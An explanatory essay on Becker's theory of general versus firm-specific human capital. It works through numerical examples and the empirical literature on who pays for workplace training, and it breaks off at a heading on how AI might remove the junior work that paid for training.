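# General and firm-specific human capital, and how AI changes employers' reasons to train

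## General skills, firm-specific skills and who pays for training

Economists use "human capital" to mean the skills and knowledge that make a worker productive, treated as an asset that somebody builds by investing in it. Schools build some of it, and employers add a good deal more through training that ranges from months-long courses to a colleague answering a question. In *Firm Training*, a review of the research, Black, Skipper and Smith (2023) judged that such training may create value on the same scale as formal schooling. Training takes money and working time, which somebody has to provide. An employer who provides them takes a risk that the buyer of a machine does not, because the trained worker can leave.

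The standard account of who pays for training comes from the economist Gary Becker. His *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) separated general skills, which are useful to many employers, from firm-specific skills, which are useful to one. Becker concluded that in a competitive labour market workers pay for their general skills, while firms and workers share the cost of firm-specific ones. This result matters again now that generative AI can do some of the junior work that used to make beginners worth their pay.

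### Two kinds of skill

General skills raise a worker's output equally at many employers. Becker's examples are a machinist trained by the army, whose skills are just as useful to steel and aircraft firms, and a doctor who interned at one hospital and can practise at others. Firm-specific skills raise output only at the present employer. Becker's examples include the training that the armed forces give astronauts, fighter pilots and missile crews for work that hardly exists in civilian life. New employees also gain firm-specific knowledge when they spend their first weeks learning how the organisation works, since that knowledge has little value elsewhere. Becker also classed hiring costs, such as agency fees, interviews and reference checks, as firm-specific. They teach no skills, but the firm earns a return on them only while the employee stays.

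A skill can be general without being useful everywhere. Carpentry raises output mainly in the construction industry, as Becker noted, and French legal training does little for a lawyer in the United States. But a building firm that trains a carpenter cannot keep the return to itself, because any other builder can hire the carpenter. Carpentry therefore counts as general when the question is who pays for training. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) made the same point about printing in *Beyond Becker*, a survey of later theories of training. Knowing how to run a printing machine is of limited use outside the industry, but many firms within it use similar machines.

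Whether a skill is general or firm-specific depends on the labor market as well as on the content of the training. Becker observed that workers in an isolated company town have no other employer to go to, so every skill they acquire, even typing or arithmetic, is in effect specific to the company. Where firms compete hard for staff, other employers will bid for most skills.

Most training is partly general and partly firm-specific. When a bank trains a recruit to assess loans, the recruit learns a skill that every bank wants, but also learns about that bank's own forms, software and customers. Becker treated each piece of training as the sum of a completely general part and a completely specific part. The larger the specific part, the larger the share of the cost the firm will bear.

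### The equilibrium condition

Without training, the theory of a competitive labour market is short. A firm pays each worker a wage equal to the worker's marginal product, meaning the revenue that one more worker brings in. If it paid more it would lose money, and if it paid less a rival would outbid it. Training breaks this period-by-period equality, because a firm can accept a loss on a worker this year in return for a gain later. What has to balance over the whole employment is the present value of what the firm receives and what it spends. Becker took the simple case in which all the training happens in an initial period, numbered 0, and arrived at

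MP₀′ + G = W₀ + C

The terms have exact meanings:

- MP₀′ is what the trainee could have produced in the training period by spending all of it on ordinary work.
- W₀ is the wage the firm pays the trainee in that period.
- C is the full cost of the training. It adds the firm's outlay on instructors, materials and equipment, which Becker called k, to the output that the trainee gave up in order to learn.
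- G is the firm's later return, the present value of the amounts by which the trained worker's output exceeds the trained worker's wage: G = Σ (MPₜ − Wₜ)/(1 + i)ᵗ, where i is the interest rate and the sum runs over all the periods after the training.

Retellings often omit the prime on MP₀′. Without it, MP₀ is what the trainee actually produced while learning, and the matching condition is MP₀ + G = W₀ + k, where k is only the outlay on training. Combining actual output with the full cost C counts the trainee's lost working time twice.

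Now suppose that the skill is general. After the training the worker produces more, and would produce just as much more for any competitor. If the firm pays less than that output, a competitor can offer a little extra, take the worker and still make a profit. The bidding stops only when the wage equals output. Every term in the sum for G is then zero, and the condition shrinks to

W₀ = MP₀′ − C

Trainees pay for their training by accepting lower wages. The gap between what they earn and what they could have produced equals the full cost of the training. They have a reason to accept this because their own wages will later rise by the full increase in their output. Pay during training therefore combines income with the purchase of an asset, so a trainee can look poor in that year's statistics while having good lifetime prospects. The earnings of trained people also start lower and rise more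 steeply with age than those of untrained people.

A firm has an incentive to provide training that brings it no return if workers will pay at least what the training costs, just as it would with any other product. Becker (1964) made this point in a footnote to *Investment in Human Capital*, a chapter of the book *Human Capital* that reworked the 1962 paper. He added that workers may prefer to buy training from an employer instead of a school when the learning and the work complement each other.

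The same logic determines how much training takes place. Acemoglu (2024) shows this with a two-period model in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lectures 7-9*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the model, τ is the amount of training, c(τ) is its cost, y₀ is the trainee's output in the training period and y₁ + f(τ) is output afterwards. More training is worthwhile as long as an extra unit adds more to later output than it costs, which is true up to the level τ* where c′(τ*) = f′(τ*). In equilibrium, firms offer exactly τ* and pay a wage of y₀ − c(τ*) during training and y₁ + f(τ*) afterwards. If a firm offered any other amount, it and its recruits would have a smaller total to divide, so a rival could attract those recruits with τ* and a slightly better deal and still make a profit. The market therefore reaches the efficient amount of training even though firms bear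 none of the cost.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case with no interest, a worker can produce $60,000 in a training year. The full cost of the training is $20,000. After training, the worker produces $80,000 in one more year of work.

If the skill is general, rivals will pay a trained worker 80, so the firm has to pay 80 too. In the training year it pays 60 − 20 = 40. This wage doesn't depend on how the 20 is split between lost output and direct outlay. If the lessons reduce output by 8 and the instructor costs 12, the trainee produces 52, and 52 − 12 is again 40. Over the two years the worker earns 120, the same as an untrained worker on 60 a year. The training just breaks even here, as Becker assumed it would in a market in full equilibrium, though a worker with more years ahead would gain from it.

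If the skill is specific, other employers will still pay only 60 after the training, because the worker is no more productive for them than before. The worker produces the extra 20 only at the firm that provided the training, so competition does not decide who gets it. Becker answered that question by considering how each arrangement affects turnover.

Suppose first that the firm pays for all the training. It pays the worker 60 in both years, loses 20 in the training year and earns it back in the next. But a worker who can earn 60 elsewhere has no reason to stay, and if she leaves, the firm doesn't recover its 20. The firm can give her a reason to stay by raising the later wage to 70. The job then pays 130 over two years, against 120 elsewhere, and attracts more applicants than the firm can take. So the firm lowers the training wage to 50, which brings the number of applicants back in line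 with the number of places. The worker and the firm now share both the cost and the return, as each gives up 10 in the training year and gets 10 back in the next.

The opposite arrangement, in which the worker pays the full cost and earns 40 during training and 80 afterwards, fails for a similar reason. The firm would make no profit on her after the training, so it would lose nothing by dismissing her. If it did, her wage would fall from 80 to 60.

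Becker's general formula covers all of these cases. If a is the fraction of the total return that the firm collects, then

W₀ = MP₀′ − (1 − a)C

and each side pays the same fraction of the cost as it collects of the return. With a = 0 this is the rule for general training, and with a = ½ it gives the 50 of the example. The table adds a mixed case, in which other employers can use 12 of the 20 of extra output and the firm and the worker split the remaining 8.

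| Kind of skill and who pays | Pay in training year | Pay afterwards | Outside wage afterwards | Firm's gain or loss in training year | Firm's gain or loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, worker pays | 40 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Specific, firm pays everything | 60 | 60 | 60 | −20 | +20 |
| Specific, worker pays everything | 40 | 80 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Specific, equal shares | 50 | 70 | 60 | −10 | +10 |
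| Mixed, specific part in equal shares | 44 | 76 | 72 | −4 | +4 |

The equal split is only an assumption. In Becker's account, the shares depend on how strongly quits respond to wages and layoffs to profits, on the cost of funds, and on each side's attitude to risk. Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, had earlier described a head clerk whose knowledge of the business is worth several times his salary to his employer but perhaps less than half his salary to anyone else. Marshall thought the clerk and his employer would settle his pay by bargaining, with no determinate outcome. Becker replied that Marshall had overlooked the effect of wages on turnover, which narrows the range of possible wages.

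However, a worker who accepted 50 during training on the understanding that 70 would follow has an outside offer of only 60 once the training is over, so the firm may be tempted to pay 61. In Acemoglu's notes, the two sides bargain over the reward for specific skills after the investment, so each can take advantage of what the other has already spent. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A firm that wants to keep its staff has some reason to pay the promised 70, but Becker's equations include nothing that would force it to.

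### Quits and layoffs

The worker with the specific skill now earns 70, produces 80 and could get 60 elsewhere. Becker based his predictions about turnover on how far her pay falls below her output and how far it exceeds what she could earn elsewhere.

If demand falls for this firm's product alone, so that the same work brings in 10 per cent less, the specifically trained worker brings in 72. That is still more than her wage, so the firm keeps her. A colleague with general training also brings in 72, but the market wage for his skill is still 80, so the firm lays him off. The firm's past spending on training does not affect these decisions, because that money is gone either way. A worker who brings in more than she costs is worth keeping even if training her was a mistake.

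A fall of 20 per cent takes her output to 64, below her wage. If the firm thinks the fall is permanent, it will lay her off as well. If it expects a recovery, it may keep her at a loss, because she might take another job if laid off, and the firm would then lose its investment in her. But a worker who has paid for part of her own specific training does not want to abandon it, so she is more likely to wait for the firm to call her back. An employer who knows this can lay her off for a while with little risk of losing her. The firm also has less reason to keep her in a general slump than when it alone is in trouble, because other jobs are scarce.

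If outside pay rises from 60 to 65, the worker with specific training, who earns 70, stays. Her colleague with the general skill earns exactly what other firms would pay him, so he leaves for any firm that offers a little more. Becker therefore predicted that workers with more specific training would quit and lose their jobs less often, and that both rates would vary less over the business cycle. He also suggested that the wish to protect investments in specific training had helped to spread pension plans that penalise employees for leaving early.

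Firms pay a premium over outside offers for firm-specific skills, which no other firm wants, because they have invested their own money in them. They pay no such premium for general skills, even though competition is fiercest for the people who have them.

Economists usually gauge firm-specific skills by testing whether pay rises with years at the same employer, beyond its rise with years of work in general. Acemoglu's notes report an estimate by the economist Robert Topel that ten years with one employer raise pay by about 25 per cent beyond the effect of experience. The notes caution that able workers may change jobs less often, which would inflate the figure, and that firms may hold back pay until later in a career for reasons unrelated to skill. Specific skills could also be large without raising wages, if the firm collects the return. Studies of workers who lose their jobs find large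 and lasting falls in earnings, as one would expect if some of their skills were useful only at their old firm, but some of these workers may have lost an unusually well-paid position, such as a union job. The evidence is compatible with Becker's account of specific skills but does not measure them well.

### Poaching, wage floors and credit

Poaching means hiring a worker whom another firm has trained, without paying for the training. Becker argued against the older view that firms provide too little general training because they fear poachers, though many people think he showed it to be true. Acemoglu and Pischke trace the older view to Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist who argued in 1912 that firms lack the right incentive to invest in workers who can quit and use their skills elsewhere. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, writing in 1943 about poor countries, thought industrialisation required a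 trained workforce and did not expect the market to produce one. Both arguments led to the conclusion that governments should subsidise training at work.

In the older argument, using the figures above, a firm that pays a trainee 60 and bears the training cost of 20 itself must hold her later pay to 60 to recover its money. But a rival would offer her 61, and others would bid more until her pay reached 80 and the first firm had lost the whole 20. Because the firm expects this, it trains nobody.

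The argument is correct if the firm pays for the training, but it leaves out the worker's own reason to invest. If she pays by accepting 40 in the training year, the firm has recovered its costs before any rival appears. If she then leaves, the firm can hire an equally good replacement at 80. The rival doesn't profit from hiring her either, since it pays 80 for 80 of output. In Becker's model, poaching moves generally trained workers from one firm to another but doesn't affect how much training they receive.

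Supporters of the older view often compared training with research. They thought that a firm that trains workers gives away the benefit to its competitors, just as a firm does when it invents a process it cannot patent or keep secret. Becker replied that "a skill cannot be used without permission of the person possessing it". The worker owns the skill as a patent-holder owns an invention, so she has an incentive to pay for it. Specific skills are a partial exception, because when a worker with specific training leaves, her employer loses the share of the training it paid for. The new employer still gains nothing from the skill, because it has no use for it.

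Becker's example of an employer that mishandled general training was the American military. It paid at least part of the cost of training pilots and mechanics, and then paid them less than civilian employers would. Recruits readily signed up for a first term of skilled work but tended to leave afterwards, and re-enlistment was lowest among those whose skills were most useful in civilian jobs. Well over 90 per cent of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the forces. Acemoglu's notes list military pilots among the cases that fit the model, because they work for low pay and then earn far more at an airline. Becker's account better explains why the forces recruited so easily for first terms. Clearer examples of workers paying for their own training are the historical apprentices who worked for very little until they had mastered a trade, and the securities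 brokers, often with business degrees, who earn close to the minimum wage until they have their professional certificate.

A wage floor is one thing that can stop workers from paying for their training. It is the lowest wage an employer can give a trainee, whether set by law, custom or the need to live. If the floor is 50 in the general-skill example, the worker can contribute only 10 of the 20 that the training costs. The firm will not pay the other 10, because it cannot recover the money from someone whose market wage will be 80. Instead, it offers a shorter course that costs 10, or an ordinary job at 60 with no training. Society loses nothing if the worker has only one year of trained work ahead, because the training would just break even. But if the worker has two years ahead, the training would yield 40 for a cost of 20, so going without it loses a net gain of 20.

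A drop in what the trainee can produce has the same effect as a rise in the wage floor. If the trainee produced 45 instead of 60, the training wage would have to be 25. The theory therefore applies directly to the possible loss of junior work to AI.

On Becker's assumptions, a minimum wage can only reduce training for the workers it affects. Acemoglu and Pischke, in *Minimum Wages and On-the-Job Training*, confirmed that his theory predicts this and showed that the prediction depends on perfect competition. A minimum wage can lead firms to train more when there is wage compression, meaning that pay rises by less than output as workers become more skilled.

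The other obstacle is a credit constraint, the worker's inability to borrow against the higher pay that training will bring. It is most severe when training costs more than the trainee can produce, or c(τ*) > y₀ in the notation of Acemoglu's notes. A trainee who can produce only 15 while the training costs 20 would have to pay the firm 5 for the year. Apprentices in earlier centuries often paid fees to their masters, but they had to get the money from someone. Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, thought that parents were the only people very likely to invest much in a young person's abilities. He contrasted the son whose father could support him through years of nearly unpaid training in a skilled trade with the boy who had to work as an errand-boy, a job that paid well at first but had no prospects.

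A constraint can matter long before pay falls to zero. A wage of 40 may be too little to raise a family on, and even a worker who could survive on it would usually prefer to borrow and spread the sacrifice over later, better-paid years. Acemoglu and Pischke doubt that lenders will often agree to this, because they cannot easily tell which borrowers will do well or make sure that borrowers put in the effort. Becker (1994), in *Investment in Human Capital* in the third edition of the book, also attributed under-training to workers' difficulty in financing investment in themselves. He was responding to the claim that new industries need tariffs because they train workers for everyone else, and he argued that loan insurance, subsidies and better information would address the problem more efficiently than protection.

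Acemoglu and Pischke stress that in a competitive market, firms will not pay for training when workers cannot borrow to pay for it themselves. A rival can still offer the worker 80 once she has the skill, so the firm still cannot recover its costs and the training does not happen.

Becker's equations don't account for a further problem, which even a worker with savings faces. She accepts 40 in return for a promise of training, but the employer controls how she spends her time. An unscrupulous firm can put her on ordinary work all year and keep the difference of 20. Courts can seldom tell good mentoring from bad, and outsiders see too little of what happens inside a firm for its reputation to protect workers much. If workers expect such promises to fail, they will refuse the low wage, and the outcome is the one Pigou feared. Acemoglu and Pischke cite Germany as a country that has built institutions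 to deal with this problem. Outside bodies and works councils there check what apprentices are taught, and trades set their own examinations.

It is hard to establish how often workers pay for training, because a trainee's low wage may have other causes, as Ma, Nakab and Vidart (2025) pointed out in *Who Pays for Training*. They tested four ways of dividing the cost against data on firms from more than 100 countries and administrative records from China and Mexico. In these data, more productive firms train more, and firms that pay out more of their revenue to workers train less. Only the versions in which firms bear a substantial share of the cost after hiring fitted this pattern. Such firms lose something when a trained worker leaves, and in the paper's model the prospect of poaching reduces training, most of all in small firms.

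## Why many firms pay for general training anyway

German apprenticeships are the best-known evidence against the rule that firms never pay for general skills. People outside the firm set the curriculum and examinations, so other employers know what an apprentice's certificate covers. A trainer at a large bank told Acemoglu and Pischke that apprentices there typically had no time to learn about the bank's own products. Even so, firms spend more on apprentices than the apprentices' work brings in during training.

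The figures come from a 1991 survey of training firms by Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Training. The institute added up the costs of apprentices' pay, trainers' pay, materials and outside courses, then subtracted the value of the apprentices' work. It valued that work at a skilled worker's wage, adjusted for the apprentices' lower productivity.

| German marks per apprentice per year, 1991 | All firms | Fewer than 10 employees | 500 or more employees |
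|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost | 29,573 | 27,473 | 35,692 |
| Value of the apprentice's work | 11,711 | 12,221 | 10,311 |
| Net cost | 17,862 | 15,252 | 25,381 |
| Net cost, leaving out part-time trainers | 6,340 | 1,646 | 17,886 |
| The same, if skilled workers produce twice their wage | −5,371 | −10,575 | 7,575 |

The fourth row leaves out the cost of part-time trainers because the firm might employ them anyway. On that measure, apprentices in the smallest firms nearly cover their own costs, as Becker's theory requires. Large firms lose money even in the last row, which doubles the value of the apprentice's work. That row would give Becker's theory little support in any case, because the theory assumes a competitive labour market, and workers who produce twice their wage are not in one.

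Other employers also pay for portable skills. Consulting firms pay graduates substantial salaries during full-time classroom training. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (Kessler and Lülfesmann, 2002) cites a survey of evening MBA students at Berkeley in which about 80 per cent had an employer who paid some or all of the tuition.

### When pay rises by less than output

Acemoglu and Pischke explain this spending by wage compression. Let f(τ) now stand for the whole output of a worker with training τ, and w(τ) for her wage. The firm keeps the margin

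Δ(τ) = f(τ) − w(τ)

In Becker's market this margin is zero at every level of training. If wages rise more slowly than output, the margin grows with training, and the firm has a reason to pay. Suppose that workers cannot contribute. The firm then trains up to the level τ_f at which one more unit of training costs as much as it adds to the margin:

c′(τ_f) = f′(τ_f) − w′(τ_f)

The efficient level, as before, is where c′ = f′. The firm therefore stops short of it whenever training raises pay at all.

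A firm gains from paying for general training only if the gap between what a worker produces and what she is paid grows with her skill. Suppose a firm pays every worker $10,000 less than she produces. An untrained worker produces $60,000 and is paid $50,000, and a trained worker produces $80,000 and is paid $70,000. The firm makes $10,000 on either worker, so it gains nothing by training the untrained one.

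In a variation on the earlier example, a worker's pay rises by only half of the gain in her output. Before training, she produces 60 and earns 60. After training that costs the firm 20, she produces 80 and earns 70. The firm recovers 10 of its 20 if she stays for one year and breaks even if she stays for two. It can do better than break even by shortening the course. For example, the course might have four parts that each cost 5, with later parts adding less to her output than earlier ones.

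| Part of the course (cost 5 each) | Extra output per year | Extra output over two years | Firm's half over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Every part adds more to output than it costs, so the full course is efficient. The firm pays for only the first two parts, spending 10 and collecting 13. The other two would have cost 10 and added 14 to output.

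The worker gains from training too, but Acemoglu and Pischke find that whether she helps pay for it depends on when the two sides decide. If each decides separately once the job has begun, whichever side wants more training pays for all of it. If the worker's pay rose by only 30 per cent of the gain, for example, the firm would pay for three parts of the course and she would pay for none, even if she had the money, because even the first part would bring her 4.2 for a cost of 5. If the firm instead offers a package of wage and training before she accepts the job, the two share the cost and choose more training than they would separately.

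### Why rivals do not bid the wage up

A firm can pay 70 to someone who produces 80 only if no rival offers her 79. Acemoglu writes the wage as

w(τ) = v(τ) + β[f(τ) − v(τ)]

where v(τ) is what the worker could earn elsewhere and β is the share of the remaining surplus that she wins by bargaining. The firm keeps (1 − β)[f(τ) − v(τ)]. That amount grows with training only if outside pay rises more slowly than output.

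Search costs are one reason a firm might profit from paying for general training. Workers spend time and money looking for another job, and firms spend time and money replacing workers, so both save by staying together and bargain over how to split the savings. If the firm gets a fixed share of output, its profit per worker rises as the worker becomes more productive. Even if skilled workers bargain for a larger share than unskilled ones, the firm's profit per worker still rises as long as output grows enough to make up for its smaller share.

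Private information about ability has a similar effect. An employer learns in the first years which recruits suit the occupation and dismisses the rest. Other firms cannot easily tell an able worker who quit from a weak one who was dismissed, so they offer both the same wage. Suppose an able worker produces 60 without training and 80 with it, while a weak one produces 50 either way. If half the people looking for work are able, outside firms will offer 55 to the untrained and 65 to the trained. Training raises the able worker's output by 20 but her outside offer by only 10.

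When few able workers quit, most job seekers are people whom firms have dismissed, so outside offers are low and able workers stay. When many quit, outside offers are better, so more leave. Either pattern can persist in Acemoglu and Pischke's model, which they use to explain why German firms train more and keep their workers longer than American firms. Stevens (2012), in *Human Capital and Competition*, also derives distinct national patterns of training and job mobility from a model in which the two affect each other.

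Acemoglu and Pischke used military service to test the idea on German apprentices. The draft takes people regardless of what their employer thinks of them, so a new employer has no reason to suspect that a former conscript was a poor worker. Conscripts who had left their training firms did earn significantly more afterwards than people who had quit or been laid off. Kessler and Lülfesmann, who favour a different explanation of firm-sponsored training, concede that their model cannot explain this result.

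Other employers may also be unsure how much a worker has learned. The economists Eliakim Katz and Adrian Ziderman argued that this uncertainty lets the firm that trained workers keep them for less than the full market wage for their skills. The argument fits company courses in the United States better than German apprenticeships, where a public examination certifies the skill. It also implies that certificates could discourage firms from training, because they would help workers earn that full wage.

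Laws and unions can compress wages directly. Suppose firms normally pay workers 10 less than they produce, and the law sets a minimum wage of 50. A worker who produces 50 would otherwise earn 40, but the firm must pay her 50 and makes no profit on her. If the firm trains her to produce 60, her pay stays at 50 and the firm keeps the entire gain. Without the gap of 10, her pay would rise to 60 after the training, and the firm could not recover the cost.

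To test Becker's prediction that a higher minimum wage reduces training, Acemoglu and Pischke followed young Americans from 1987 to 1992, a period that included several state and federal increases. They found no evidence of a reduction, although David Neumark and William Wascher had earlier found a large one. Acemoglu and Pischke calculated that, if Neumark and Wascher's estimate were right, California's minimum wage would have reduced affected workers' training by four times as much as there was to lose. But in states with low minimum wages, only 2.7 per cent of young workers near the minimum received any training, so such studies have little training in which to detect a reduction. Studies of unions disagree about whether members receive more or less training.

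Comparisons between countries are loosely consistent with wage compression. In the mid-1980s, an American at the ninetieth percentile of pay earned about 5.6 times as much as one at the tenth, compared with about 2.3 times in Germany. About 72 per cent of young German workers received formal training from their employers, compared with 10 per cent of Americans in their first seven years of work. However, the surveys measured training differently, and a narrow gap between high and low earners does not prove that training a particular worker raises her pay by less than her output.

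### When poaching becomes a real loss

When wages are compressed, a rival can profit by hiring another firm's trainee, which it can't do in Becker's market. If the trained worker produces 80 a year and earns 70, the rival can offer 71 and make 9 a year from training it didn't pay for. The first firm then loses the 10 a year that was meant to repay its investment.

Stevens (1999), in *Should Firms be Required to Pay for Vocational Training?*, calls skills transferable when they are useful to more than one firm but firms do not compete for them hard enough to raise the wage to the value of the worker's output. This may be because only a few firms use the skill, firms need somewhat different versions of it, or workers are slow to hear of other jobs. The worker, the firm that trained her and any later employers then share the return on the training, though the later employers paid none of its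 cost.

The course becomes shorter still if the firm expects to lose trained workers. Suppose the firm in the example expects one in four to leave as soon as the training ends. Its expected return on the second part of the course falls from 6 to 4.5, less than the cost of 5, so it pays for only the first part. Neither a loan nor a contract that set the wage and the training in advance would correct this. According to Acemoglu and Pischke, the worker and the firm would still ignore the benefit to her next employer.

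This loss is greatest at intermediate levels of competition for workers, where under-investment is worst in Stevens (1994), *A Theoretical Model of On-the-Job Training with Imperfect Competition*. A firm with no competitors cannot lose its trainees to one, and under perfect competition later employers have to pay workers the full value of what they produce. In the same model, firms also give too much purely firm-specific training, because such skills tie workers to the firm and so reduce the benefit that goes to other employers.

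Acemoglu and Pischke argue that the market fails even when firms and workers can make good contracts. Moen and Rosén (2004), in *Does Poaching Distort Training?*, reach a different result from a model in which finding a job is costly. If a firm and its employees can coordinate efficiently, for instance through long-term contracts, these search costs do not distort training. Without such coordination, there is too much turnover and too little general training, but a training subsidy would still make matters worse. Much therefore depends on how well real employment contracts can divide the gains when a worker moves.

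Whether other employers profit from a firm's training also depends on why wages are compressed. Stevens points out that in Acemoglu and Pischke's model of private information about ability, other employers compete for the workers who come onto the market and make no profit on them. Firms in the model still train too little, so a shortage of training does not prove that poachers are profiting.

### Where general and specific skills mix

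Economists usually illustrate firm-specific skills with small things, such as knowing whom to ask when something needs doing. Such knowledge seems too minor to explain the large wage losses that can follow when people leave a long-held job. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, suggested that every skill may be general while the combination a firm needs is specific. His example was a small Silicon Valley company that sold tax-optimisation software. Its managers needed to know tax, economics and programming in Java. Many employers wanted each of these skills, but few or none wanted all three in the same proportions.

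In the model there are two skills, in amounts A and B, and firm i attaches the weight λᵢ to the first:

yᵢ = λᵢA + (1 − λᵢ)B

Here yᵢ is what the worker can earn at firm i. Suppose a worker has A = 90 and B = 40, and two firms put weights of λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.4 on A. She can earn 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 at the first firm and 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60 at the second. Although both firms use both skills, she would lose (λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B) = 0.4 × 50 = 20 by moving, just as if she had learned something useful only at the first firm.

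The worker decides what to learn before she knows whether she will stay. If p is the probability that she stays and λ̄ is the average weight in the market, she acquires the first skill until its marginal cost equals

pλ₁ + (1 − p)λ̄

Workers who are sure of staying learn the skills that suit their present firm, while those who expect to leave learn the skills that suit the average firm. The losses from an unexpected move are therefore largest where people seldom move. In Lazear's simulations, the extra pay from staying with one firm ranged from a tenth to nine-tenths of the extra pay from experience in general. The ratio was highest when workers had a 90 per cent chance of staying and each firm used only one of the model's two skills.

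The number of potential employers therefore affects how specific a skill is. If a third firm with a weight of 0.7 opens nearby, the worker in the example can earn 75 there, and her loss from moving falls from 20 to 5. Lazear concludes that workers will not pay the whole cost of an unusual mix of skills, so firms will pay part of it, even though each course looks general on its own.

Some findings on wages support him. In one study he cites, experience in an occupation affected pay about four times as much as time with the employer did, and other researchers found that the effect of time with the employer disappeared once they allowed for industry and occupation. His model implies this pattern if people in the same occupation use a similar mix of skills. But the pattern would also be expected if most skills were general within an occupation, so it does not settle who pays for those skills.

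Kessler and Lülfesmann show that firm-specific training can lead a firm to pay for general training even when rivals would pay workers the full value of their general skills. Their argument depends on how the worker and the firm bargain. Let G be the worker's output from general skills, which any firm would pay her, and S the extra output from specific skills. If she can bargain for a share α of her total output, she earns the larger of α(G + S) and G.

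Suppose G = 60, S = 20 and α = 0.8. The worker gets 0.8 × 80 = 64, which is more than the 60 she could earn elsewhere, and the firm keeps 16. If general training raises G to 70, she gets 0.8 × 90 = 72 and the firm keeps 18. Her outside offer rises by 10 but her pay rises by only 8, so the firm gains 2 and will spend something on the training. Without specific skills, she would earn G and the firm would gain nothing.

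General training also encourages specific training by reducing the firm's side of the hold-up problem. Once G reaches 80, the outside offer matches the worker's bargained share. Above that level she earns G, and the firm keeps the entire return on any further specific skill.

The result fails if the worker can take a temporary job elsewhere while she bargains and then come back. Her pay is then G + αS and the firm keeps (1 − α)S whatever G is, so Becker's rule holds again. Kessler and Lülfesmann think this assumption is unrealistic because most outside jobs worth having require the worker to leave for good, and they cite bargaining experiments in support.

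They also use their theory to explain why apprentices cost large German firms so much, since complex internal organisation makes specific knowledge more valuable there. An earlier estimate put the yearly net cost at about 15,000 marks in industry and 7,000 in the crafts, although the apprenticeships had much the same formal structure. The explanation is plausible, but large and small firms differ in many other ways, including how they pay.

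### Free courses at temporary-help firms

Firms that supply temporary office staff provide a clear test of who pays for general training. Autor (2001), in *Why Do Temporary Help Firms Provide Free General Skills Training?*, used a 1994 Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of 1,002 American establishments. About 78 per cent offered training, and 65 per cent taught computer skills such as word processing, which are useful in almost any office. Trainees usually took the courses in unpaid hours, before their first assignment or between assignments, and had no obligation to work for the firm afterwards. They produced nothing during the course, so they could not pay for it by accepting lower wages during training. The firms could not count on trainees staying either, because annual turnover exceeded 350 per cent.

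Autor argues that a training course both attracts able workers and helps the firm identify them. Able people learn more from the course, so they will accept lower pay for a while in the hope of a better permanent job. The firm tests workers as they learn and finds out who is good before anyone else does. Until clients find out too, the firm can pay its best workers less than they are worth.

Wages were about 2 per cent lower at establishments that offered computer training than at others in the same area and occupation. Among branches of the same firm, the gap was about 3.5 per cent. Weaker workers do not seem to explain the gap, since a separate survey found that establishments with training were more selective in hiring. Establishments with training also charged clients a mark-up over wages about 5.5 percentage points higher, and their workers were about 60 per cent more likely to move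 into a permanent job with a client in a given month.

Competition between temporary-help firms increased training. A one-standard-deviation rise in competition went with a nine-percentage-point rise in the share of firms offering word-processing courses. Competition also narrowed the pay gap between establishments with and without training. In Becker's model, by contrast, the amount of training does not depend on the number of competitors.

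The findings contradict Becker more on when training is paid for than on who finally pays. Autor calculated that establishments would need to set wages about 1.4 per cent lower to recover their training costs, which is close to the wage gap he found. Workers therefore seem to repay much of the cost, but only after the course, when in Becker's theory competition should prevent the firm from collecting it. The investment was small, at an average of $118 per trainee in 1995. A firm that can recover that sum through a few months of slightly lower wages may be unable to recover the cost of a three-year apprenticeship.

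### Do trainees accept lower pay?

If workers pay the full cost of general training, each extra dollar spent on it should lower their wages during training by a dollar. Bishop and Kang (1996) tested this in *Do Some Employers Share the Costs and Benefits of General Training?*, using two American surveys that asked employers about training costs, workers' productivity, and how useful the skills were at other firms. Trainees generally earned no less than equally qualified people in jobs without training. Among recruits to the same job, those who needed more training earned less, but the difference was too small to cover the extra cost. Wages did not fall when an existing employee entered a formal training programme.

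Comparisons between trained and untrained workers can hide a real cut in pay, because firms tend to train their ablest people, who would have earned more anyway. The comparison of recruits to the same job is less vulnerable to this problem. But recruits who need extra training probably have less experience, so part of their lower pay may reflect inexperience rather than a contribution to the cost of training.

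Bishop and Kang also compared growth in wages with growth in productivity, which removes fixed differences in ability. If workers pay for general training and receive the whole return, their wages should rise by more than their productivity, because wages start low to cover the cost of training and then catch up with output. But Bishop and Kang found that general training raised productivity significantly more than pay. Acemoglu and Pischke report that in earlier studies of the same kind, measured productivity growth was ten times wage growth. The productivity scores were employers' subjective ratings, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

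Training also raised pay more for workers who left than for those who stayed, the reverse of what purely firm-specific skills would produce. This suggests that the skills were general and that the training firm had been keeping part of the return. Bishop and Kang reject the claim that workers pay all the costs and receive all the benefits, but accept that workers pay much of the cost and receive much of the benefit.

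### How many trainees leave?

Employers often say in surveys that they hesitate to train because other firms will take their staff. Stevens warns that such complaints do not show that poaching causes a loss to society. Employers in a perfectly competitive market would also decline to pay for general training, and would give the same reason. Such a loss depends on whether the new employer pays the worker less than she produces.

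In a 1997 survey by the Confederation of British Industry, employers said their training was highly transferable but also made people more likely to stay. The confederation took this as evidence against poaching. Stevens concluded nearly the opposite, reasoning that if training binds workers to a firm, the firm has some power over their wages, and a poacher can profit under those conditions.

According to figures from the political economist David Soskice that Kessler and Lülfesmann cite, German firms with five to nine employees kept about 56 per cent of their apprentices after training, while firms with more than 1,000 kept about 87 per cent. Rivals took fewer than the remaining 44 and 13 per cent, because some apprentices left for military service and others were ones the firm did not want to keep. The smallest firms lose the largest share of their apprentices, but they also spend the least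 on them after subtracting the value of the apprentices' work. Large firms make the substantial investments, and most of their apprentices stay long enough to start repaying that money.

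## The view that AI removes the work with which juniors paid for training

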